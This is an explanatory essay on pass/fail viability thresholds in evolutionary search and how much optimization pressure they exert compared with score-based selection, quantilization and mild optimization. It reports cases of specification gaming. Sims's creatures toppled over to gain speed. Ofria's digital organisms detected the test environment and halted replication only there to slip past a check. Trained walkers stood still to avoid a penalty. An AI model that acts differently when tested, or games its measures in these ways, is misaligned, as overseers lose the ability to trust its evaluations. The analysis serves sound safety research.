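# Viability thresholds compared with satisficing, quantilization and mild optimization

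## Selection by score and selection by pass mark

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that searches for good designs by repeatedly copying candidates, altering the copies at random and choosing which ones to copy next. Most of these programs select by score, so candidates with higher scores leave more descendants. Some instead use a pass mark, or *viability threshold*, which is a pass/fail test that determines whether a candidate may stay in the search or reproduce. Passing by a wider margin gives a candidate no advantage. Researchers call this kind of test a minimal criterion. Many programs that use one also favor novelty, so among the candidates that pass, those that behave least like their predecessors leave the most offspring.

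Pass marks bear on AI safety because many of the field's worries start from a system that optimizes a score too hard. A search that stops optimizing at "good enough" might avoid the problem, or the optimization pressure might reappear elsewhere. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, asked whether anyone can productively and predictably control open-ended search, which keeps innovating with no final target. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that such systems optimize no fixed, explicit objective, so designers have little to guide them with, and guidance that worked early in a run may stop working later.

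### The search loop

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that evolution can happen in any medium that combines replication, variation and selection. All three are simple in a computer. The program holds a *population* of candidates, each a data structure that serves as a genome. It replicates a candidate by copying its data, then varies the copy by changing a few entries at random, which is called *mutation*. The program then tests the new candidates, selects some of them as parents, and repeats the process.

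Selection usually relies on a *fitness function*, a formula that gives a candidate's behaviour a numerical score. For a legged robot, Lehman and colleagues suggest using the distance it walks before it falls. The program breeds from the controllers that made the robot walk farthest, because their offspring may make it walk farther still.

Suppose the program picks parents at random. Copying and mutation still produce some kinds of candidate far more often than others. For example, they produce many controllers that make a robot fall over at once and few that make it walk. The probabilities with which candidates arise before any selection form the *base distribution*. The term comes from the literature on quantilizers, which are agents that choose at random from the better options under such a distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* applies it to the outputs of a model. In an evolutionary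 search, it applies to the candidates that copying and mutation produce without selection. Selection in one generation determines the parents of the next, and so changes what mutation produces from then on. The base distribution for a whole run therefore differs from the base distribution for a single late generation.

*Optimization pressure* is how far selection moves outcomes from what the unselected process would produce. A search that ends with the same mix of robots as the lottery has exerted none, however long it ran. One that ends with nothing but robots of a kind the lottery would turn up once in a billion tries has exerted a great deal. (It is possible to count the pressure in bits, roughly one for each halving of the odds.)

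### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A fitness function is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. In the early 1990s, the computer artist Karl Sims wanted virtual creatures, built from jointed blocks, that could travel over land. He scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the early runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, turning their height into speed, and some added a somersault to gain a little more speed. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before timing began.

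That program did not malfunction. Toppling is fast, and random mutation produces it sooner than walking. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Its more familiar wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so part of a top score comes from something other than the goal. A basketball coach who drafts on height alone gets tall players, some of whom cannot play. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes outcomes outside the range where the correlation held. Sims's creatures look like a case of this, since ground speed was probably a fair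 sign of locomotion among squat bodies but a sign of falling among towers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates causal Goodhart with written answers. If informative answers tend to be long, a proxy may come to reward length, and selecting on it then gives longer answers that are no better.

How much harm follows depends on how the error is distributed. The measure M can be written as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. If G and ξ are independent and follow the same bell curve, a candidate that scores 4 units above average on M is, on average, 2 units above average on G. Half of its lead is error, but harder selection on M still increases G. For bell-shaped discrepancies, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak version of the law. If ξ instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of G, huge errors are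 more common than huge successes. The very top scores then consist mostly of error, and among them M and G correlate negatively. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the law benign where further optimization still helps, weak where it becomes useless, and strong where it does damage.

Pressure on a proxy can widen its gap from the goal and still improve the goal, so it is not always bad. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the literature as finding that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with pressure, whatever the optimizer intends. In the benign bell-curve example, the goal improves even though the gap grows from 1 to 2 as the score rises from 2 to 4.

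The best argument for turning pressure down without turning it off comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies so as to maximize

λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − D(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ is a base distribution, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another), and λ is what they call optimization pressure. With λ near zero the agent hardly leaves P₀. With λ very large, only the proxy counts. They prove that however little information the designer can supply about what is really wanted, some proxy and some positive λ give a better result than the best policy chosen in ignorance, provided that some of the equally good-looking ignorant policies are in truth better than others. They also prove that full optimization of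 the proxy ends in catastrophe, as they define it, unless the proxy carries an enormous amount of information. That proof assumes, in its basic form, that the true values of different outcomes are independent of one another, which is a strong assumption. And the theorem about moderate pressure says that a good setting exists, with no recipe for finding it. Strictly speaking λ is a dial, and D is the distance that turning the dial produces. For comparing search algorithms the distance is the more useful quantity, since most of them have no such dial.

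### Why Lehman and Stanley dropped the score

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, worried less about proxies that can be satisfied in the wrong way than about objectives that keep a search from reaching them. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), they proposed that a search might do better to ignore its objective and reward new behaviour. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) presents the more general hypothesis that most ambitious objectives do not reveal a path to themselves.

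Their example is the woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers straight apart doesn't free them. They must first be pushed together, which would lower any score for the distance between them. Researchers in evolutionary computation use the word *deception* for problems like this, where following the score upward leads to a dead end.

Novelty search scores a candidate by how far its behaviour is from behaviours the search has already found. This requires a *behaviour space*, a set of measured features used to compare behaviours. In the main experiment of *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), simulated robots had to navigate mazes with dead ends close to the goal. The fitness version rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, while the novelty version rewarded them for finishing where few others had. On the harder maze, the fitness version succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and the novelty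 version in 39.

They also ran the lottery, selecting robots at random, and it succeeded in 4 runs out of 40. Selection by score did exert pressure, since the robots bunched up in the cul-de-sacs, but it was no better than random selection for reaching the goal.

A second task was two-legged walking. Random controllers nearly always fall, so a score for distance tends to reward falling forwards. Over 50 runs, the novelty version produced gaits that covered 4.04 metres on average in 15 simulated seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for the fitness version. Its best gait covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 for the fitness version's best.

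These tasks suit novelty search, and Lehman and Stanley do not claim that it is better in general. When they removed two outer walls from the hard maze, the novelty version reached the goal in only 5 runs out of 100, and the fitness version in 2. Without those walls, a robot could wander into empty space in a slightly new direction and count as novel without learning anything about mazes. The walls had helped to limit the possible behaviours. Lehman and Stanley suggested that in a task without walls, a pass mark could set a limit by removing some behaviours from consideration.

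Lehman and Stanley took the idea of the pass mark from their reading of natural evolution, set out in their 2010 paper *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*. They propose seeing evolution as a process that finds many ways of doing the same thing, whereas biologists and programmers commonly describe it as a contest in which organisms become better and better adapted. Bacteria, oaks and whales live very differently, but all meet the requirement to survive and reproduce. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) treats that requirement as one of a vast range of possible pass marks. In Chromaria, an artificial world that Soros and Stanley built, a creature passes by planting itself somewhere with colours like its own.

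This reading of evolution is contestable. Lehman and Stanley describe as controversial the view behind it, that selection does not explain the growth of complexity, and they concede that there is no evidence of nature explicitly searching for novelty. They can point to forces that favour the unusual, since an organism with a new way of living escapes competition, and in some species rare types have an advantage in mating. But organisms also differ in how much they reproduce. One that leaves ten surviving offspring passes the same test as one that leaves a single offspring, but its descendants will tend to crowd out the other's. Whether the reading is right about biology matters little for designing algorithms, because a programmer can build a search that applies a pass mark and counts nothing beyond it.

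An experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria shows that it matters whether candidates still compete outside the test. Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Under this pass/fail test, replication rates stayed flat for a while and then rose. Lehman and colleagues report that the organisms had evolved to pass by halting their replication in response to inputs peculiar to the test environment. The pressure to replicate faster came from the main environment, where faster replicators still left more copies, and the test only changed which of them got through.

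### Ten metres in a minute

A simple example helps compare the different kinds of selection. A designer who wants simulated robots that can walk sets a viability threshold of ten metres in a minute. The designer sets no limits on joint force, noise or how high a robot may rise off the ground. One generation contains these four robots.

| Robot | Distance in a minute | Joint force (share of motor limit) | Greatest height |
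|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 12 m | 30% | 1.0 m |
| Sprinter | 48 m | 95% | 1.1 m |
| Hopper | 11 m | 90% | 3.0 m |
| Shuffler | 8 m | 10% | 0.9 m |

If selection goes by distance, the sprinter leaves the most offspring. Under the pass mark alone, the shuffler is eliminated and the other three have an equal chance of being selected. If selection also rewards novelty, and height is the only measured feature, the hopper has the best chance, because its height differs from its nearest neighbour's by almost two metres, while the walker's and the sprinter's differ by ten centimetres. If the behaviour space recorded joint force instead of height, the hopper and the sprinter would look nearly alike, and the hopper would lose that advantage.

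The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimizing an objective that depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Joint force, noise and height are variables of this kind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of Russell's claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on shared resources, and a machine maximizes a proxy that includes only some of them. If the process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value, because as long as any of it remains, the machine can trade a little of it for more of an attribute in the proxy.

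In one of their examples, value is the sum of four attributes, and the sum of the attributes' squares cannot exceed 100. Assume no attribute can fall below zero. The best arrangement gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A machine that maximizes only two of them raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

The theorem concerns proxies of which more is always better, so it does not cover a pass mark. A robot that has covered its ten metres gains nothing by giving up silence for speed. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell, makes a similar point about a machine that manufactures widgets. If told to make as many as possible, the machine has reason to take over the world, but if told to make 15, it might just do its job. But the reply adds that in an uncertain world, a machine that must keep output at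 exactly 15 has reason to eliminate every source of variation, and near-perfect reliability is itself an extreme. A threshold of at least ten metres, applied once, does not reward such exactness, though a search that tested the same robots repeatedly on uneven ground would favour the ones that almost never fail.

*Thresholded novelty search* combines a viability threshold with a ranking by novelty. One claim about it is that the pass mark reduces optimization pressure. A robot that must travel ten metres gains nothing by travelling an eleventh, so outcomes should stay nearer to the base distribution than if robots were ranked by distance. An opposing claim is that novelty pressure still drives every unconstrained dimension to extremes, because once the search has filled the ordinary range of joint force, noise and height, only values outside that range count as new.

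## How viability thresholds work in open-ended search

What a search does with the candidates that pass partly determines which of these claims is more accurate. The threshold only determines which candidates are eliminated. The published algorithms treat the remaining candidates in quite different ways, and some reintroduce a score at another point.

A viability threshold can be written as a function V that gives each candidate x the value 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). Most programs compute V by measuring one or more features of the candidate and checking each against a limit, such as the ten metres for the walking robots.

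The *pass rate*, p, is the share of unselected candidates that clear the threshold. If copying and mutation alone produced 1,000 robots and 20 of them covered the required ten metres, p would be 2%. The share of the current population that passes can be much higher, because after a few generations most robots descend from robots that passed. Soros and colleagues make the same point, noting that a threshold can be very *strict*, meaning hard to satisfy, even when many members of an adapted population clear it.

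If the program picks parents uniformly at random from the candidates that pass, a passing candidate that arises with probability b(x) becomes a parent with probability b(x)/p, where p is the probability that a candidate passes. A failing candidate never becomes a parent. Passing candidates therefore keep the proportions in which they arose. If mutation produces nine passing walkers for every passing hopper, the parents will also include about nine walkers for every hopper.

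### Passers ranked by novelty

Minimal criteria novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2010, is thresholded novelty search with a fixed threshold. Each generation runs as follows.

1. The program tests every candidate and records its behaviour as a point in behaviour space.
2. It computes the candidate's novelty, which is the average distance from that point to its nearest neighbours in the current population and in an archive of earlier behaviours.
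3. It checks the candidate against the threshold and sets the novelty of every failure to zero.
4. It breeds the next generation from the candidates with the highest resulting scores.

The selection score is therefore V(x) multiplied by the novelty of x. A robot that moves in an entirely new way scores zero if it covers 9.9 metres, but receives its full novelty score if it covers 10.1. The threshold need not measure performance; in the maze without outer walls, it can require only that a robot stay inside.

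Candidates that pass the threshold still compete with one another, but on how different they are, so their ranking keeps changing during a run. A hop that scores well in the fifth generation may score badly in the fiftieth, because by then the archive contains many similar hops.

### Equal turns for everything that passes

*Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) describes Chromaria, an artificial world that does not rank its creatures. Each creature is a coloured image steered by a neural network. It starts at the centre of a white world with coloured borders and has 200 time steps to move and make one attempt to plant itself. The program sorts the pixels of the creature's body into eight colours, does the same for the patch of ground the creature senses, and compares the proportions. If they differ by no more than 12.5%, the creature plants.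 Otherwise the program removes it. An attempt too close to the starting point also fails, so a creature has to travel to pass.

A successful creature joins a queue of at most 100 parents. The program works through the queue in order, takes one offspring from each parent, then starts again. It inserts each successful offspring directly ahead of its parent, so every creature already in the queue reproduces before the newcomer does. Once the queue is full, each newcomer displaces the oldest member. A creature's turn does not depend on how closely it matched the ground.

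As in nature, individuals that pass the threshold can leave different numbers of descendants even though they are all treated equally. A lineage whose offspring plant more reliably will fill more of the queue over time, without any explicit preference for it in the program.

The bodies of successful creatures stay in the world, and later creatures can plant on them. A creature with new colours therefore gives others a new way to pass. To test this effect, Soros and Stanley made planted creatures invisible to the others' sensors in 10 of their 20 runs, so only the original background and borders could support planting. After 50,000 reproductions, the positions along the creatures' paths varied about 3.4 times as much in the normal runs as in these controls in one world, and about 2.5 times as much in another. A pass mark with no ranking can thus produce variety, but much of the variety in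 this experiment depended on creatures changing what it took to pass. Soros and colleagues later found that the strictness of the colour match strongly affected whether evolution kept diversifying.

*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) describes an algorithm in which the viability thresholds change as the populations evolve. It evolves two populations together, one of mazes and one of neural networks that steer a robot through them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze in the current population. A maze may reproduce if at least one current network solves it. The algorithm has no behaviour space or archive, and it gives a network no extra credit for solving a maze faster or solving more mazes.

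A single run produced a broad range of mazes and of successful routes through them. The mazes became more complex as the run went on, even though the search had no score or reward for novelty and nothing in its rules favoured complex mazes. But a run that begins with simple mazes has more room to drift towards complexity than away from it, and each new maze that a network can solve gives the networks another way to qualify. A later version of the algorithm limited how many networks could qualify by solving the same maze, which kept the population diverse without comparing genomes.

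Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, identify two drawbacks of this design. Once a network has solved a maze, its descendants are under no pressure to solve it better, so the search does not show how well a network could do. The algorithm also discards any maze that no current network can solve, even if one of them could learn to solve it with a little training. From the standpoint of mild optimization, the lack of pressure to improve might be attractive, but Wang and colleagues regarded it as a defect and restored that pressure in their own algorithm.

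### A pass mark for problems and a score for solvers

POET evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. A course's genome sets features such as stump height, gap width and ground roughness. Each course has its own *agent*, a neural network that controls the walker and learns to cross that course. The walker earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting its body or using its motors, and loses 100 points for falling. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

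The run begins with flat ground and an untrained agent, and then repeats these steps.

1. A course becomes eligible to reproduce when its agent scores at least 200 on it. The program mutates eligible courses to create up to 512 new ones.
2. It tests each new course with an agent and keeps those where the score lies between 50 and 300. Below 50 the course is too hard for now, and above 300 it is too easy.
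3. It admits a limited number of the courses that pass, and removes the oldest courses when the population grows too large.
4. It trains every agent to get the highest score it can on its own course.
5. From time to time it tries agents on one another's courses, and replaces a course's agent if a visiting one scores higher.

Only a limited number of courses can enter, so the program has to choose among those that pass. In their general description, Wang and colleagues give priority to the most novel courses. In their account of the walking experiment, the courses with the lowest scores enter first, which favours the hardest ones that still qualify.

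The limits stay fixed at 50 and 300, but the set of courses that fall between them changes as agents train. A course on which the best available agent scores 40 is rejected, but it may pass after that agent has trained longer. This solves the problem of the maze that is slightly too hard, because POET can admit a course long before any agent has mastered it.

To test whether moving through many courses helped, Wang and colleagues trained new agents directly on three difficult courses that POET had created and solved. They used the same learning method, with five runs of up to 16,000 steps on each course. The new agents' best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on a course with high stumps, while POET's agents scored more than 230 on all three. The new agents had learned to move forward, stop before the first dangerous obstacle and stand still until time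 ran out, which avoided the penalty for falling.

The choice of courses favoured POET, because it had already solved all of them. But earlier work had shown that the learning method was competent on a standard course with similar but easier obstacles, so the method was not simply weak. Wang and colleagues also compared POET with a control that built a direct sequence of increasingly difficult courses towards the same challenges, and the control also failed on many of them. Transfers between courses proved essential, as they allowed an agent that had learned something useful on one course to replace an agent stuck on another.

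In POET, the viability threshold applies to the courses, while the agents maximize a reward in the ordinary way, with all the weaknesses of a proxy. The threshold keeps supplying the agents with courses on which they can maximize further. For the question of optimization pressure, this separation matters more than POET's scores, because a threshold on the courses does not restrain the agents' optimization. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which presents a successor, describes the original as still grappling with the balance between creativity and optimization.

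### Thresholds that rise with the population

In Chromaria, minimal criterion coevolution and POET, what it takes to pass changes because the surroundings or the available partners change. Other algorithms tie the threshold to rival candidates' scores, which departs further from the idea of "good enough".

Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2014), in *PMCNS*, describe progressive minimal criteria novelty search, in which candidates must meet an increasingly strict fitness requirement. The threshold starts at the lowest possible score, so everyone passes. Gomes (2013) gives the rule for raising it in generation g:

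threshold(g) = threshold(g−1) + S × max(0, v(g) − threshold(g−1))

Here v(g) is the score at a chosen percentile of the current population, and S sets how quickly the threshold moves toward that score. Candidates at or above the threshold have their novelty as their selection score, and the rest have zero. In the main experiments, v(g) was the median score and S was 0.25.

Suppose the walking robots' median distance stays at 8 metres. The rule then moves the threshold to 2 metres in the first generation, 3.5 in the second and 4.6 in the third, and by the tenth it has reached about 7.5. In practice the median rises, because the program keeps removing the slowest robots, and the threshold rises with it. The threshold never comes down, even if the population gets worse.

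Once the threshold has caught up with the median, a candidate passes if it scores at least as well as about half the population, so passing depends on rank. A robot that covers 12 metres passes easily when the median is 8 but will eventually fail if the median reaches 30, even though the robot has not changed. One can check for hidden ranking by improving every rival's score while holding the candidate and its surroundings fixed. The verdict can change if the threshold follows the median, but not if it is fixed at ten metres.

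A pass mark looks mild because exceeding it brings no advantage, and a rising threshold removes that feature too. The sprinter's 36-metre lead over the walker, which gives it no advantage under a fixed threshold, keeps it eligible for many more generations under a rising one. The program therefore selects for distance over the whole run, even though it treats all passers alike on distance within any one generation.

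Gomes tested the method on a swarm of five robots that had to share one charging station. Fitness was weighted 90% on the share of robots alive at the end and 10% on the swarm's average energy. When the behaviour space recorded only survivors and energy, the progressive threshold did about as well as pure novelty search. When it also recorded speed and distance from the station, pure novelty search spent much of the search on swarms that died in different ways. The progressive threshold reached significantly higher fitness there, while still finding the same broad range of behaviours.

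The rising threshold and a much simpler method, which added novelty and fitness with weights of 75% and 25%, both clearly beat pure novelty search in the larger behaviour space. This would be expected if the rising threshold works largely by putting fitness back into selection. However, in later tests on two swarm tasks, Gomes and colleagues found that the rising threshold outperformed the weighted sum, so the way fitness is put back has some effect on the results.

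Viability evolution also tightens its limits, but it does not reward novelty. Mattiussi and Floreano (2003), in *Viability Evolution*, argued that natural evolution includes elimination as well as selection, and proposed an algorithm with both. Maesani, Fernando and Floreano (2014), in *Artificial Evolution by Viability Rather than Competition*, kept only elimination. Their program first sets limits wide enough to include an entire random population. It then tightens all the limits together towards the user's targets until at least 5% of the candidates fall outside, and removes those candidates. The survivors reproduce until the population returns to its former size, and the program tightens the limits again. The run ends when the limits reach the targets.

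Small cuts like these add up. Suppose the program measures one feature, offspring are exact copies of their parents, and all survivors reproduce equally. Fourteen cuts of 5% remove the lower half of the original population. After ninety, only descendants of the top 1% remain. The outcome is the same as if the program had ranked the original population and kept the top 1%, even though candidates never compete directly with each other to reproduce.

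In viability evolution, the limit stops at a fixed target. If the target is 10 metres, the limit never eliminates a robot that covers 12, so the method ranks only the candidates that fall short of the target. Progressive minimal criteria novelty search has no target, so its threshold can keep rising for as long as the population improves.

Maesani and colleagues argue that their method, viability evolution, behaves differently from truncation selection, in which a program ranks the population and discards the bottom part. In viability evolution, the population varies in size, the limits move, and the program favours small families when it chooses parents. In their tests, it preserved more genetic diversity than a conventional algorithm on all ten single-objective problems and ended with more distinct solutions on nine, but it needed about 1.4 times as many evaluations. The preference for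 small families accounts for part of this advantage. When Maesani and colleagues gave the conventional algorithm the same preference, viability evolution found more solutions on only four problems and did about equally well on the rest. They accept that a competitive algorithm with suitably adaptive settings might perform similarly. Their evidence supports a claim about diversity, but doesn't show that a tightening limit is free of ranking.

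In one sense, a moving threshold is the most effective way to maximize a score. Maesani and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that an optimal selection procedure adjusts a cut-off on fitness during the run and selects every candidate above it. For a single choice of parent, any rule that never gives a worse candidate a higher chance than a better one is a weighted average of simpler rules: always take the best candidate, draw evenly from the best two, draw evenly from the best three, and so on. An average is never higher than its highest component, so at least one of these simpler rules must do as well as the original. The proof doesn't give a practical way to find the right cut-off, but it means that equal treatment above a threshold is no evidence of mildness, because the optimal procedure also treats the candidates it selects equally.

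### Finding the first candidate that passes

A fixed threshold gives the search no direction until something passes, which helps explain why designers make thresholds move. If the threshold is 10 metres, a robot that covers 9.9 metres is no more likely to become a parent than one that falls over at once. Copying and mutation continue, but without selection to guide them the search amounts to random draws. If the draws are independent and each passes with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average.

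One test by Maesani and colleagues shows how long it can take to find a viable solution by chance, even in a small problem. They wanted settings for two currents in an electronic filter, each encoded in ten bits. Most interesting problems have far more than twenty bits, but even twenty give 1,048,576 combinations. Only 296 of these met all three performance requirements. A random combination therefore passes about once in 3,500 tries, and a random starting population of 300 has roughly an 8% chance of containing even one that works.

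Soros and Stanley hold that open-ended evolution needs a *nontrivial* threshold, one that requires real interaction with the world, because otherwise the population can decay into trivial behaviour. In their theory, evolution therefore has to start from a seed that already passes. They compare this seed to the first cell on Earth, which began with the means to reproduce. For Chromaria, they evolved the starting bodies interactively, choosing among them by hand, and then used novelty search to find a neural network that could steer such a body to a matching patch of ground before the open-ended phase began. They note that the choice of seed influences which paths evolution explores, so some of the selection that shapes the outcome happens before the threshold is applied.

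Minimal criterion coevolution must start with a maze and a network that can solve it. POET avoids searching for such a pair by starting with flat ground, but its first course cannot reproduce until the agent scores 200, which the agent achieves by maximizing its reward. Progressive minimal criteria novelty search and viability evolution let every candidate pass at first and then raise the standard. This guides the search towards the eventual requirement, but it also requires ranking candidates along the way.

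A fitness score can steer evolution in the wrong direction. In the charging-station task, Gomes estimated that only about 1% of random controllers kept even one robot alive to the end in any of ten trials. The fitness score therefore included average energy, so that evolution would have something to improve before any robot survived. In 10 of 30 runs, evolution by fitness alone never produced a swarm in which a robot consistently survived. In some of the failed runs, the robots had learned to save energy by hardly moving, which raised their score slightly but made them less likely to find the charger.

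## How much optimization pressure a pass mark exerts

The pass rate p gives a direct measure of how hard a viability threshold selects. For a search that returns only passers, the optimization pressure in bits is

pressure = log₂(1/p)

so each halving of the pass rate adds one bit. At a pass rate of 2%, the ten-metre mark exerts 5.6 bits. The electronic filter, for which only 296 of 1,048,576 combinations worked, needed 11.8.

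The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced this idea in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He proposed dividing the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved by the total number of possible outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* converts that fraction to bits by taking its negative logarithm, so reaching the second-best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the same number. A program that picks parents evenly from the passers multiplies the probability of every passing candidate by 1/p. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, which is log₂(1/p) because the ratio is the same for every passer. Any other search that returns only passers diverges from the base distribution by at least this much, and by more if it prefers some passers to others. The formula is therefore a lower bound for thresholded novelty search, which also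 ranks passers by novelty. Evolutionary biologists have a similar measure. *The “New Synthesis”* describes natural selection as compressing a population onto a small set of fit genotypes and treats the degree of compression as information gained.

Bits measure only how hard an outcome is to find by chance. *How to measure optimisation power* gives 19.9 bits to a solution that would take a million random tries, and points out that one solution can be thousands of bits harder to find than another but only slightly better. The count also depends on the base distribution. A robot that walks ten metres represents many bits of selection if mutation mostly produces robots that fall over, but almost none if it mostly produces robots that can walk that far.

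### A strict mark and a contest

Suppose that candidates' scores, measured in standard deviations from the average, follow a bell curve. A pass mark then works like truncation selection, which breeders have long used on crops and livestock. The average score of those who pass is the height of the bell curve at the pass mark divided by p, the fraction of candidates who pass (University of Washington lecture notes on quantitative genetics, 2023).

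| Pass rate | Pressure | Pass mark | Average score of passers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 bit | 0 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 5% | 4.3 bits | 1.64 | 2.06 |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5% | 7.6 bits | 2.58 | 2.89 |

The first bit raises the average by 0.80, but the bit that lowers the pass rate from 1% to 0.5% raises it by only 0.23.

Keeping the best of 100 random candidates gives an average score of 2.51, which is less than the 2.67 that a 1% pass mark achieves. The average is lower because 37% of such samples contain no candidate from the true top 1%. A pass mark avoids this problem because drawing continues until a candidate passes, which takes 100 draws on average but sometimes several hundred.

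*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of ln n − (n−1)/n nats on the divergence of best-of-n selection. For n = 100, the bound is 5.2 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for the pass mark. A pass mark can therefore exert more optimization pressure than best-of-n selection if it is set high enough.

Per bit, though, the pass mark raises scores less than the contest does. A mark that exerted the contest's 5.2 bits would pass 2.7% of candidates, and their average score would be 2.31 instead of 2.51. The average is lower for the same departure from the base distribution because the mark treats all passers alike.

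### What a fixed mark saves

A breeder who keeps everything above a mark fixed at the original median gets the same result in the first round as one who keeps the top half, but the results differ greatly over many rounds. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, keeping the top half ten times exerts ten bits of selection pressure. Only descendants of the best 1 in 1,024 remain, and their average score is about 3.4. The fixed mark exerts one bit in the first round and none after that, because everything then passes and log₂(1) is zero. The average stays at 0.80 however many rounds follow.

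A pass mark limits optimization pressure mainly because filtering the same distribution a second time adds none. The more familiar reason is that passers gain nothing from a higher score. Both reasons require the mark to stay fixed. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics* treats all passers alike, but its mark moves because it is set at a percentage of the current population.

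Mutation makes some offspring of passing parents fail. The mark removes them in every generation, so it keeps exerting pressure throughout a long run. This pressure holds the population in place without raising the score. Ignoring it would be harmless if all passing parents lost offspring at the same rate.

### Selection for passing reliably

Lineages seldom have the same chance of passing. Uneven ground or harmful mutations can make passing uncertain. Suppose one lineage passes 90% of the time and another 60%, and all passers leave equal numbers of offspring. The first lineage grows one and a half times as fast as the second, and from an equal start it is ahead by 58 to 1 after ten generations. The program doesn't compare candidates or use scores above the mark, but the probability of passing is itself a score, and selection pushes it up for as long as lineages differ in it.

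Variation between trials brings back some of the reward for a high score that a fixed mark was supposed to remove. If robots must travel ten metres to pass, and their distances vary with a standard deviation of two metres, a robot that averages 12 metres passes 84% of trials, one that averages 14 passes 98%, and one that averages 16 passes 99.9%. A higher average therefore still improves the chance of passing, though by less and less. Variation also lowers that chance for candidates that average above the mark and raises it for those that average below. Halving the standard deviation raises the pass rate of a robot that averages 12 metres from 84% to 98%, while doubling it raises the pass rate of one that averages 8 metres from 16% to 31%.

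*Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, 1999) works out the mathematics for the case in which mutation is the source of the uncertainty. In its model, a set of equally fit genotypes is surrounded by much less fit ones. Two genotypes in the set are neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other. A genotype with many neighbours in the set is *robust*, because most of its mutated offspring still pass.

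Van Nimwegen and colleagues proved that in a large population under mutation and selection, the share at each genotype settles in proportion to the principal eigenvector of the network's adjacency matrix, the table that records which genotypes are neighbours. The average number of passing neighbours settles at that matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is higher than the plain average over the network unless every genotype has the same number. A population that simply wandered around the network would have the plain average, because it would spend equal time at every genotype. Van Nimwegen's two results don't depend on the mutation rate or the size of the fitness advantage.

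In a small example network, five designs pass. One of them, the hub, is a single mutation away from each of the other four, which have no other passing neighbours. If the population were spread evenly across the designs, 20% of it would be at the hub. Under the theorem the hub holds 33%, and the average number of passing neighbours rises from 1.6 to 2. The hub has a larger share because more of its offspring walk far enough to pass, although it walks no farther than the other designs. This shift adds only about 0.07 bits to whatever pressure the pass mark already exerted, but a large, uneven network could add much more.

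Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory on simulated RNA molecules of 18 bases, which replicated about once per time unit if they folded into a target shape and 10,000 times more slowly otherwise. They mapped a network of 51,028 sequences that fold correctly. Each sequence has 54 possible single mutations, of which an average of 12.0 preserve the shape (range 1 to 24). The theory predicted that an evolving population would average 15.7 shape-preserving mutations per sequence. The simulated populations converged on that average whether they started from a sequence with many such mutations or one with few.

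That is a 31% rise in robustness produced by a rule that treats all correct folders alike. The practical effect is more modest, with the share of offspring that still fold correctly rising from about 61% to 65% at the higher of the two mutation rates in those runs, where half of all copies mutate.

The effect also requires a large and varied population. If the population size times the mutation rate is well below one, nearly all members are identical, the population wanders evenly over the network, and the extra robustness disappears. In the RNA simulations, the effect reached its full size once that product was around 500. A search that mutates every offspring would reach that value with 500 candidates. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) extends the argument to proteins. *The Effect of Recombination on the Neutral Evolution of Genetic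 Robustness* (2008) finds that mixing parents' genes also concentrates a population in the robust parts of the network.

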